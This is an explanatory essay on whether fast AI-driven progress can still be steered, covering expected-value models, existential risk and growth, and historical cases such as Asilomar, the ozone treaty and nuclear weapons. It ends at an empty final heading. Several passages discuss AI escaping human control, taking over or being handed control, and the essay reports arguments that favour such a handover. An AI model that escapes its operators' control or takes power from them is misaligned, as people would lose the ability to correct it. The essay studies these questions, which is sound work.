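# Can AI-driven progress that outruns human hopes still be steered toward good outcomes?

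## What is the disagreement about?

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to speed up science, industry and invention enormously. They disagree about whether people could still direct that change, and about how much people would lose if they could not. The dispute includes company founders, philosophers, economists and many bloggers. Newcomers will find it hard to follow because the parties often use the same words for different complaints.

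"Outrunning human hopes" can mean that progress brings things nobody had thought to want, or that it arrives before people have decided what to do with it.

*Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), the written version of a lecture Jack Clark gave at Oxford, includes a small, welcome example of AI exceeding what a person had imagined. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and writes a newsletter on AI research. He had an AI system draw graphs of AI progress from papers in the newsletter's archive, then told it to make twenty more. It went through a few hundred papers, and some of the new graphs drew on papers and benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) that Clark had never seen. He could not have hoped for those particular graphs because he did not know there was anything to draw. But he could still choose what to do with them, since he could read them in his own time and ignore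 any he liked.

By contrast, people have always wanted cures for the main diseases of old age. But if they all came within a single year, pensions, inheritance and the length of a working life would need new rules at about the same time, faster than parliaments can make them. Clark thinks change could come this quickly in every field, because if AI systems begin to build better AI systems, what used to take ten years may take one. Much of the worry is about changes that are both unexpected and fast. When something nobody imagined arrives quickly, a society has no experience to judge it by and no time to gain any, whereas a slower arrival would let people try it, complain and change course.

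### Rowing and steering

Philosophers call something an end if it is worth having or doing for its own sake, and a means if it is worth having for what it brings. For example, a fast train is a means of getting to one's family, and seeing them may be an end. Technology mostly supplies means, and people can acquire many more of them without getting any clearer about their ends.

A related distinction is between the pace of technological progress and its direction. In *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares the world to a ship and lists five ways of trying to make life better for the people aboard. Rowers help the ship reach its current destination sooner by advancing science, technology and growth, which let people do more of whatever they already want to do. Steerers look for a better destination by anticipating things such as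 climate change or advanced AI and acting beforehand. Some passengers would rather drop anchor, keeping the world as it is or returning it to how it was a generation ago. Others care most about equity, or fair dealings between the people on board. Mutineers, such as revolutionary socialists, object to the whole arrangement of who runs the ship and why.

Karnofsky says that any of the five could be the right one, depending on where the ship is going and who decided that. He thinks rowing seems to have made life better for the vast majority over the last couple of centuries, but he cannot say why, and he is wary of a dramatic acceleration. He rates the record of equity work very highly. He considers steering's record unimpressive, with communism as an embarrassing example. He still backs steering because he thinks people can now foresee some of the big changes ahead, including the arrival of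 advanced AI.

People who talk about steering AI progress assume that its speed and direction can be controlled separately, as a crew can row hard and still hold a good course. That may be false for technology. Faster progress may be harder to redirect, or people may have no way to direct it at all.

### Von Neumann and Wiener

The suspicion that faster technological progress is harder to steer is at least seventy years old. In *Can we survive technology?*, an article for the magazine Fortune, the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann (1955) observed that for two centuries firms, armies and states had mostly used faster machines to do bigger things over larger areas, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits set the time that most activities take. This expansion relieved the strains that technology caused. By 1955, he argued, the effects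 of technology had reached roughly the size of the earth, which left no room to expand further. Additional speed would now leave people less time to respond, as nuclear weapons showed, since a minor invention could decide a war before the other side could devise a defence.

Von Neumann did not think people could solve the problem by banning dangerous inventions. He argued that technology provides only means, "applicable to any purpose, indifferent to all", and that useful techniques lie too close to harmful ones for anyone to keep them apart for long. He concluded that "for progress there is no cure", and put what trust he had in a long series of small, correct decisions. He left open whether people could adjust fast enough, noting only that the species had come through such tests before. Some of his forecasts were badly wrong. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades, and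 that people would by then be intervening in the climate on a large scale. These errors hardly weaken his argument, since he also warned that most first guesses about a technology's social effects are wrong, but they do weaken the case for steering by long-range forecast.

Five years later, Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) examined the same mismatch between one operator and one machine. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He argued that a machine need not be cleverer than its operators to escape their control; it may be enough that it is faster. After ten to twenty hours of training, checkers programs of the day could beat their programmers. A programmer could in principle work out how the program had won, but perhaps not until long after the game was over. When a machine is running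 something more important than a game, criticism that comes that late is useless.

Wiener also did not think an off switch would be enough, because the operator has to know in time when to use it. He compared an operator who lacks this knowledge to someone with locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder that leaves the muscles sound but prevents people from standing up because they cannot feel where their limbs are. He therefore attacked the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use their new powers, the better.

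### Alignment, superintelligence, recursive self-improvement

In one of Wiener's examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory does what he programmed it to do, but not what he wanted. Wiener did not use the word "alignment", but AI researchers now use it for the degree to which an AI system does what people want. The word also applies to social systems such as markets and states, which can serve people's wishes well or badly.

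Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. So far, the clearest examples of AI surpassing people are in narrow fields. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the dangers of AI written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the board game Go as an example. Within a year, AI went from never having beaten a human professional in a match to never losing a match to the strongest ones. A superintelligence would be just as superior to people in science, business and war.

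Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea to the 1960s and I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion". Clark compares it to a 3D printer that could print itself a finer print head without outside technology. Anthropic already has a partial version. In one experiment, a team of nine AI agents carried out the research, but a single researcher still had to set the initial directions.

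### Four positions

One camp accepts the speed of AI progress, provided that AI also helps people choose well. Clark, who belongs to this camp, urges people and institutions to use AI now to explore what they might want from it, because those who ignore AI now will only be able to react later. He does not much like the pace, and thinks a coordinated global slowdown would likely be good if anyone could arrange it.

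Others want to limit the speed of AI progress so that people keep control. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they call for an aggressive policy response. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that every plan he knows of either lets AIs take charge or is at least as doomed, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place.

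In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) deny that anyone is steering technological progress. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and they liken humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not divert from the valley below. On this view, people give up little by going fast, and the three think people gain a lot in wealth and longer lives.

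Others think a good future need not be directed by humans at all. Ruxandra Teslo, who opposes them, describes two such views in *Handing over humanity* (2026). On the "handover" view, humanity survives but entrusts its course to a benevolent AI. She reads the blogger Scott Alexander as favouring this once people are satisfied that the AI is fully aligned. "Successionists", such as the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, would welcome AI as humanity's replacement.

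Some of these camps are closer than others. Clark and Mowshowitz would probably agree that a slower pace would be better, but they disagree about what to do while nobody has arranged one. Barnett and colleagues concede more than their stream metaphor suggests. If barriers can delay the stream, people can control the pace of change even where they can't choose the outcome, and Barnett and colleagues say that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. Their argument requires that delay change only the date of the outcome. Luke Drago's reply, *Technocalvinism*, rejects this and argues that people can still practise what he calls differential tech development, which means developing some technologies ahead of others. If defences can come before the weapons they defend against, a delay in the right place changes the outcome as well as its date.

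The disagreement over handing control to AI is different, because no forecast about AI could settle it. Someone who would hand control to a sufficiently good AI treats human control as a means, worth having until something else gets better results. Teslo treats self-determination as part of what is worth keeping about being human, so for her it is at least partly an end. Evidence could be more useful in assessing another fear, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They suggest that people may gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there, without anyone deciding to hand it over.

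Oldenburg and Papyshev divide the field differently. They compared texts by MIRI, by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible, and by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does now to marginalised people. They conclude that all three camps present the path of AI as already fixed, and so narrow what governments will consider. That seems too strong for two of the three. MIRI's researchers say policy can avert the catastrophe they expect, and DAIR, by Oldenburg and Papyshev's own account, holds that people can reshape AI or refuse it. But the comparison does include the view, often left out of arguments about superintelligence, that people may reject a particular system because of what it does to them today.

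### Late 2026

The question is pressing because some people expect major advances in AI soon. Clark said in May 2026 that an AI system able to develop its own successor could exist within two years, though his list of dated predictions puts it in December 2028. By November, Teslo was hearing people in San Francisco speak of a few months. Teslo concedes that the people closest to a technology are not especially good at predicting its effects on society, but AI systems went from passing a bar exam in 2023 to co-authoring new mathematical proofs in 2025, and Claude now writes most of the code inside Anthropic. The argument has also spread beyond specialist blogs. On 1 December, Will Marshall (2026) wrote in TIME, in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had by then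 disavowed such a handover, and within days Connor Williams (2026) challenged the disavowal in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. Williams repeats Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and notes that the general public strongly dislikes the idea. Teslo is most troubled that the people building AI, who warn that it might kill everyone, still have some authority over it but have not formed a reasonably definite idea of what they want it to do.

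## Is it better to reach the future sooner?

Barnett and colleagues want fast automation partly because its benefits would arrive earlier. That would help people waiting for a cure, but it is less obvious that humanity does better over its entire future by reaching each stage of progress sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord, who describes himself as an advocate for progress, found a gap in the usual argument for it when he tried to model its value.

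### The area under the curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the future as a curve. Its height, v(t), is how well things are going for humanity at time t, and the curve stops at T, when human history ends. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve between now and T. Readers can supply their own theory of what makes things go well, whether happiness minus suffering or something that includes knowledge, art or equality. They only have to accept that value is roughly a quantity and belongs to particular times, so that it can be added up over time. The model leaves out any part of morality that is not about value, such as rules that nobody may break. Someone like Teslo, who cares about self-determination, would have to count it as part of v(t) or weigh it separately.

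Suppose a burst of effort puts all progress, moral and institutional as well as scientific, a year ahead. The whole curve then moves one year to the left, and people skip a year at today's level. If the end date T stays the same, history gains an extra year at the final level, so the change in value is about v(T) − v(0). If T also comes a year sooner, nothing replaces the skipped year, and the change is about −v(0). In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research institute Forethought, Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

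For example, suppose life today is worth 1 unit a year and improves by 0.02 units every year, so that v(t) = 1 + 0.02t, and history ends in 100 years. The area under this curve is 200 units. Moving the curve a year to the left makes each of the hundred years better by 0.02, a total gain of 2 units. But if the end also comes a year sooner, people lose the last improved year, worth 3.01 units, and finish 1.01 units worse off, which is the value of the first year they skipped. They break even if the end comes about 0.66 of a year sooner, because the third of a year they keep, at about 3 units a year, makes up for the skipped year.

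Nobody knows whether faster progress would leave the end date unchanged or bring it forward. If the only possibilities are that the date stays the same or comes a full year sooner, advancing progress in the example is a good bet as long as the chance that it stays the same is above roughly one in three. If the final years were ten times as good as today's, a chance of one in ten would be enough. So someone who expects the far future to be much better than the present can consistently favour faster progress while thinking that it will probably hasten the end.

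An asteroid or the death of the sun would come on the same date however advanced people were. Nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow decline into bureaucracy and decadence would probably come sooner if progress sped up. Ord points out that natural extinction risk is small and that progress seems to be adding larger risks, but he does not try to settle which kind of ending is more likely. He objects that historians and economists have built a detailed case that progress improves lives without asking whether it also shortens humanity's future.

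Clark expects AI to do ten years' work in one, which is poorly modelled by moving the curve by a year. Ord calls a lasting change of rate a speed-up, and it raises the stakes because its effects grow with the length of the future. In the example, a permanent speed-up of 1 per cent gains about 1 unit if the end date is fixed, and loses 1.98 units if the end comes proportionally sooner. With a moving end, a tenfold speed-up would take humanity through all the same levels with a tenth of the time at each, and so leave a tenth of the value. However, Ord doubts that many speed-ups are lasting. Farming sped up human history, but it began independently in at least five places, so whoever started it first probably only made it happen sooner.

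### Discounting

Economists usually discount later benefits, giving them less weight than earlier ones, and this can reverse the result. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, the gain from moving the curve in the example shrinks from 2.00 to about 0.86 units. The lost final year is a century away, so its value shrinks much more, from 3.01 to about 0.41. Advancing progress is then worth about 0.45 units even if it brings the end forward by a full year. Any rate above about 0.8 per cent turns the loss into a gain.

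Ord accepts that it makes sense to discount money, because people in the future will probably be richer and get less out of each extra dollar. But v(t) measures value itself, so it already includes that adjustment. Another reason to discount is a preference for having good things early, but Ord cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to somebody else. The model can account for the risk that nobody will be around to enjoy later benefits by treating T as uncertain. Without these reasons, a case for progress that depends on discounting amounts, in Ord's words, to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

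This seems right for future generations. It is harder on people alive now, some of whom would die before the benefits came if progress slowed. Nick Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence starts from their position.

### Growing out of danger

The main reply to Ord is *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. They argue that faster progress can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever wipes out humanity or ruins its future for good. Their basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per year of such a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. If X is the hazard rate added up over all future years, the chance of never suffering one is e^(−X).

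Suppose the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. The risk people run at each level of technology is the hazard at that level multiplied by the time they spend there, and faster progress cuts that time. This helps if more advanced technology eventually makes the world safe enough that the hazard added up over all time is finite. If it never does, catastrophe is certain eventually, and faster progress cannot make it more likely, though it can make it happen sooner. Stagnation also makes catastrophe certain eventually, because even a small constant hazard adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sets the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to get through the nuclear standoffs again.

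They argue that the danger will eventually fall, even though technology has so far increased it, because safety is a luxury. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need what these produce. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The danger therefore rises and later falls, as pollution has been found to do in some growing economies, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

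In their model the hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β. Here A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people actually consume, and α and β set how strongly each affects the danger. A planner chooses x. Two conditions do most of the work:

- β must be larger than α. This means that people can always reduce the hazard by putting all their new productive capacity into safety and consuming no more than before.
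- A further number, γ, must be larger than 1. It measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Below that threshold the hazard does not fall fast enough, and even the best policy leaves catastrophe certain in the end.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, in line with common estimates. They set today's hazard at 0.1 per cent a year and choose the other values so that the hazard peaks in about 25 years. These values give humanity about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. A sudden leap ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten years of a risk slightly over 0.1 per cent a year.

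Even a change that small would easily outweigh the loss in Ord's model, which is ten skipped years at today's level. The leap makes survival about 1.1 per cent more likely, which for a future of a million years is worth some eleven thousand average years. Ord himself says that advancing progress could be good even with a moving end if it skipped some of the risk along the way. So whether faster progress is good for the long run depends largely on whether Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumptions hold.

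### Where the reply could fail

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's strongest result is about technologies that are dangerous because they exist, such as nuclear arsenals. Other dangers come from the act of inventing something new. If each invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, making the same inventions faster leaves the total risk unchanged, and only stopping reduces it. Doing several dangerous things at once may be worse than doing them in turn. They call the effect of speed on this kind of risk ambiguous. They find that good policy can make faster progress safer, but mainly when one safety measure covers many dangers, as testing wastewater for new diseases does. Policy helps less when every laboratory needs its own equipment.

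AI poses both kinds of danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of using a model of a given capability, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Slower development prolongs the first danger and does not change the second, so it would be a mistake unless people used the extra time to make the models safer.

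*AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work to support the view that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. It gives the example of ten steps towards safe AI, which would mean less exposure to risk if they took five years instead of twenty. But that assumes hurrying the steps doesn't make them more dangerous, which is the point in dispute. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit they find in growth is that it brings strict regulation sooner.

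The basic result also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Suppose instead that technology makes the world more dangerous, while policies and safety tools make it less so but improve at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology moves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of this kind in which speeding up technology can take the chance of survival from positive to zero. This is close to what von Neumann feared, and it is a more natural assumption about the next few years than that AI, parliaments and public understanding will all move ten times as fast.

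When Trammell and Aschenbrenner let policy respond to the danger, they assume that it responds well. Actual spending gives reason to doubt this. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that in most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. For the United States alone, that would be hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that explicit spending on all existential risks was about $100 million in 2020. They think this greatly understates the effort because it leaves out regulation and work with other aims, but it is still far below the level Jones finds justified.

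Growing wealth may not lead countries to prioritise safety. In a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and that wealth doesn't necessarily remove this fear. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds a problem specific to AI. If the values of very powerful AI systems become practically impossible to change before people realise that growth is raising the risk, the turn to safety may never come.

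In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner called the supposed trade-off between growth and survival "typically illusory". In the abstract of their December 2025 revision, they instead write that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", and that there is no trade-off below this rate. This is still a strong argument against stagnation, but on this view growth could still be too fast, and AI could push it far beyond anything in the historical record.

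### From speed to differential progress

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a simpler doubt a decade before Ord's essay. In *How useful is “Progress”?* (2013), he argued that speeding up progress only makes the same future arrive sooner. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant, but the same events would then have followed a hundred years early. In comments on *link blog on effective altruism*, he suggested separating how far an action moves the world along its existing path from how much it changes that path. He thought the change of path would usually matter far more to someone who cares equally about all times.

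Ord's model supports this conclusion, though speed still has value in it. An extra year at the final level could be worth a great deal if that level is very high, but better survival odds or better values improve all the years to come. Ord estimates that if humanity could last a million years, advancing progress by a year would be worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near future. Advancing progress that much could take roughly a year of work by everyone alive, and he thinks the small gain in safety would be much easier to achieve.

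The natural response, which is also Drago's, is to aim for differential progress, which means advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others. Effective Altruism Concepts' *differential progress* explains that Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should slow harmful technologies and hasten those that reduce the harm, and that others have since extended the idea to improving humanity's values and ways of cooperating before technology goes much further. Tomasik (2013) applied it to AI in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, worrying that very powerful tools would come before society had worked out how to use them well.

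Gan's model shows how much doing safety research first could matter. It describes an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. Using numbers based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the model gives a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if the company goes at full speed. If the company first spends up to a year on safety research and then follows the same development schedule, the chance falls to 8 per cent, even if that research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Spending the same pause only on serving customers would not provide this protection. These figures depend on how much a month of research improves safety, which Gan says nobody has measured.

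Differential progress also has an uncomfortable implication for people who favor progress in general. If advancing everything would be bad, and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. In his Forethought essay, Ord accepts that this might mean promoting moral and institutional progress while delaying some economic, scientific and technological progress. Differential progress also requires someone to distinguish the beneficial parts from the harmful ones in advance, and von Neumann doubted that anyone could keep doing this for long.

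Ord says explicitly that he is not arguing that progress is bad. He leaves open that a better understanding of how humanity might end could rescue the case for advancing all progress. He also thinks that progress may well be better than stasis, even if people eventually bring about their own end, and that they may need to protect progress if it is fragile.

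## Has anyone ever steered the course of technology?

Differential progress assumes that people can choose which technologies come first. If nobody has ever managed this, AI cannot take the ability away, and Barnett and colleagues are right that going fast means giving up little control. But if people have sometimes managed it, they could lose that ability, so it matters what made their success possible.

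### Forces nobody chose

In *The Choice Transition*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas describe history as driven by a succession of forces, from physics to biological evolution to culture. Each gave rise to the next without any foresight. Humans can look ahead, but so far they do it well only on small and medium scales, such as constructing a building or running a mass vaccination campaign. Today's world of nuclear weapons, social media and climate change is far from what people in the 1870s wanted for their great-great-grandchildren.

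Cotton-Barratt and Douglas argue that much of what shapes the long run comes from people's actions without anyone having chosen the result. Shoppers who like meat, and markets that reward whoever sells it cheaply, have produced factory farms that many people find repugnant. Arms races can leave every side worse off. Older choices also persist as laws and political institutions that are hard to change, even in circumstances their founders never imagined. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas list the US constitution, the abolition of slavery and the founding of the United Nations among deliberate efforts to shape the world, some of which went well. But they doubt that the number of supporters, or their competence, explains which efforts succeeded, and they think all of them had important consequences that nobody expected.

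They argue that a powerful person, state or coalition could steer on the largest scale only if it had enough foresight to understand new forces and shape them as they emerge, cared a good deal about the long term, and coordinated well enough to carry out what its members thought best. The world currently falls far short on all three. Anyone who met these conditions would begin to choose deliberately which new forces could arise, and might do so permanently, since they could prevent any rival force from taking over. This is the "choice transition" of the title. Either a well-informed liberal democracy or an immortal dictator might bring it about.

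Cotton-Barratt and Douglas see six ways in which AI matters here:

- It could improve foresight by helping people understand the effects of their actions.
- It could improve coordination, for instance by negotiating for people who lack the time, or by inspecting a rival's compliance without leaking its secrets.
- AI agents could do the steering themselves, with or without human consent.
- Automation could concentrate power, because elites who no longer need workers have less reason to share it.
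- AI could squeeze deliberate steering out. A company can now afford some scruples because its competitors cannot grow without limit and have human owners and staff with consciences. Competitors run by AI might not have these constraints.
- Automated research could make all this happen very quickly.

The first two support Clark's hope that AI will help people choose, and the fifth is a reason to fear that it will leave them less choice.

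In a comment on the essay, Elias Schmied objects that lasting steering is harder than it sounds. He regards nearly all the earlier forces as increasingly sophisticated Darwinian competition, so permanent steering would mean controlling every kind of competition forever. That would include competition inside the steering body's own decision-making, because learning may itself depend on trying variants and keeping those that work. In *Clarifying the Darwinian Honeymoon*, Schmied adds that humanity's growing power is weaker evidence of control than it looks, because growth tends to benefit the agents driving it until something fitter replaces them. Chickens gained food and numbers from human expansion before people put them in factory farms.

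Schmied's objection counts mainly against the idea that steering could become permanent. People could restrain one dangerous technology for fifty years without controlling all competition, and most people who want to steer AI would be glad to achieve that.

### Too early or too late

Even modest steering is hard to time, as David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. Once they can see the effects, businesses, laws and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood what cars would do to the air and the shape of cities,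 millions needed one to get to work.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that they could easily correct and to look hard for signs of error, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. His advice resembles von Neumann's trust in many small decisions. The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others, and attempts to steer technology since the 1930s have had mixed results.

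### Gene splicing

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, insisted that the experiment stop, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). Mertz dropped the experiment. Berg at first saw no real danger, but he held off because he could not be certain his staff were safe. Two years later, other researchers gave *E. coli* genes for antibiotic resistance.

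In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied. The following February about 150 scientists, with some lawyers and 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume work under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the required precautions ranged from ordinary good practice for the safest experiments to airlocks and exit showers for the most dangerous. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million was expected to survive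 outside the laboratory. No legislature enacted any of this, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold funding.

This was a good answer to Collingridge, because the scientists acted before they knew how large the danger was and wrote rules that the NIH could amend as it learned more. Within a few years, experience showed that the danger was minimal. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, counted hundreds of millions of experiments since then without a documented hazard to public health. Asilomar shows that a small profession with one main funder could stop within about three years of the first alarm and agree on rules two years after that. But because the danger was so slight, it cannot show that a pause would avert a catastrophe.

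The scientists also had less control than the legend suggests. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new rules in the race to clone insulin. Critics have complained that the conference treated the matter as one of technical risk and left out most of the people the technology might affect. Berg replied that gene therapy and genetically modified food were then far off, and that the scientists expected to deal with such issues as they became imminent. But he doubted that the same approach would settle later disputes, in which people had money at stake or disagreed about basic values, both of which are true of AI.

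The conference also left aside biological warfare, which governments had taken up separately. The Biological Weapons Convention came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme. The treaty had no inspection system, so a government that wanted a military advantage could cheat with little fear of discovery.

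### The ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted a technology long after it had come into use. Companies had been selling chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, for about four decades when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that the gases would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) traces the slow diplomacy that followed. A UN conference adopted a plan of action in 1977, and negotiations on a treaty began in 1981. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research but did not require any cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments agreed to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol.

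These limits, and the amendments that tightened them, have worked. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*, the protocol's 198 parties have phased out 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The atmospheric scientist Revell says in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) that emissions at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s would have destroyed almost the entire layer by the middle of this century. If so, governments changed the outcome rather than merely delaying it.

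The ozone layer is recovering so slowly that one bad year can hide the progress. On 18 September 2026 the ozone hole reached 10.5 million square miles, but ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported that long-term recovery was on track. The US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA (2026), attributed the extra loss to the weather. A more serious worry, reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), is that space debris and rising emissions of chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

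The protocol also led manufacturers to replace many of the banned gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties amended the protocol to cut those too. They could do this because they already had an organisation, regular scientific reviews and a fund for helping developing countries comply, into which UNEP says donors had paid nearly 5.1 billion dollars by May 2023. Because industry could make substitutes, nobody had to give up refrigerators, which is probably why acting so late did not do more harm.

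### Nuclear weapons

Some people did see the danger of nuclear weapons early. In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their results on nuclear chain reactions secret, but a group in Paris published anyway. By August he had changed his approach and drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The United States destroyed Hiroshima less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. A few officials and scientists had made the main decisions in secret.

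After the Second World War, governments tried to control atomic energy. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over it, but wanted controls in place before giving up its bombs, and the Soviet Union refused. The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in 1949. A few months later President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb to go ahead, although the government's scientific advisers had recommended against developing one.

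Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test of whether humanity can control technology, because a state has no substitute for a weapon so much more powerful than any other. They seem to be right about the invention of these weapons, but governments have had more influence over who has them and how they are used. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. About half a century after that, nine countries have them, South Africa has dismantled the six bombs it built, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Some of the credit belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and to alliances that protected countries without bombs of their own, and luck may also have played a part. This record is weaker evidence of control than it seems, because if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to observe the failure.

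### Social media

No government ever made a comparable decision about social media. The most important early law, which the US Congress passed in 1996, eight years before Facebook existed, protected websites from most liability for what their users post. After that, the companies made most of the choices. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006 and its Like button in 2009, and the big platforms came to rank posts largely by how likely users were to react to them. Facebook had a billion monthly users by the end of 2012, but the European Union did not adopt a broad law on the platforms' duties until 2022, and Australia began to bar children under 16 from holding accounts only in December 2025. Researchers still disagree about how much harm the platforms have done to teenagers.

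This is an almost pure case of Collingridge's dilemma. In 2006 a legislator who wanted to restrict the News Feed would have had no evidence to cite. Within a decade the evidence was accumulating, but advertisers, newspapers and political campaigns had come to rely on the platforms. It was also hard for any one company to hold back on its own, because users and advertisers could move to a rival with a more absorbing feed.

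Of the three conditions that Cotton-Barratt and Douglas set, coordination seems to have made the most difference. Szilard foresaw the bomb before anyone had built one and cared deeply about the danger, but he could not get physicists in two countries to keep their findings secret. The governments that saved the ozone layer had far less foresight, since the damage had already begun, but they acted together. If this is right, AI tools that help rivals negotiate and check each other's promises could help steer technology more than better forecasts would.

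### The case that nobody steers

Barnett and colleagues think such successes matter little, because people control only technologies they can easily do without. They begin with inventions that several people made independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Spanish and the Aztecs had both developed irrigation, currency and bureaucracies to collect taxes, despite having had no contact for more than ten thousand years. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, similarly concluded from such coincidences that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

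Barnett and colleagues add that bans last only where there is a good substitute. The United States could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because it could burn coal and gas instead. But Britain could not keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad in the early nineteenth century, and American restrictions on strong encryption failed in the 1990s. They accept that the worldwide halt to human cloning looks like an exception, but point out that cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage. AI that could do every job would have no substitute and would bring benefits quickly, so Barnett and colleagues expect no country to forgo it for long.

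The ozone treaty fits this argument well, because substitutes were available. Asilomar fits it too, because the scientists paused only briefly and then went ahead. So these cases give little reason to hope that people will permanently give up a very useful technology.

### What stays open

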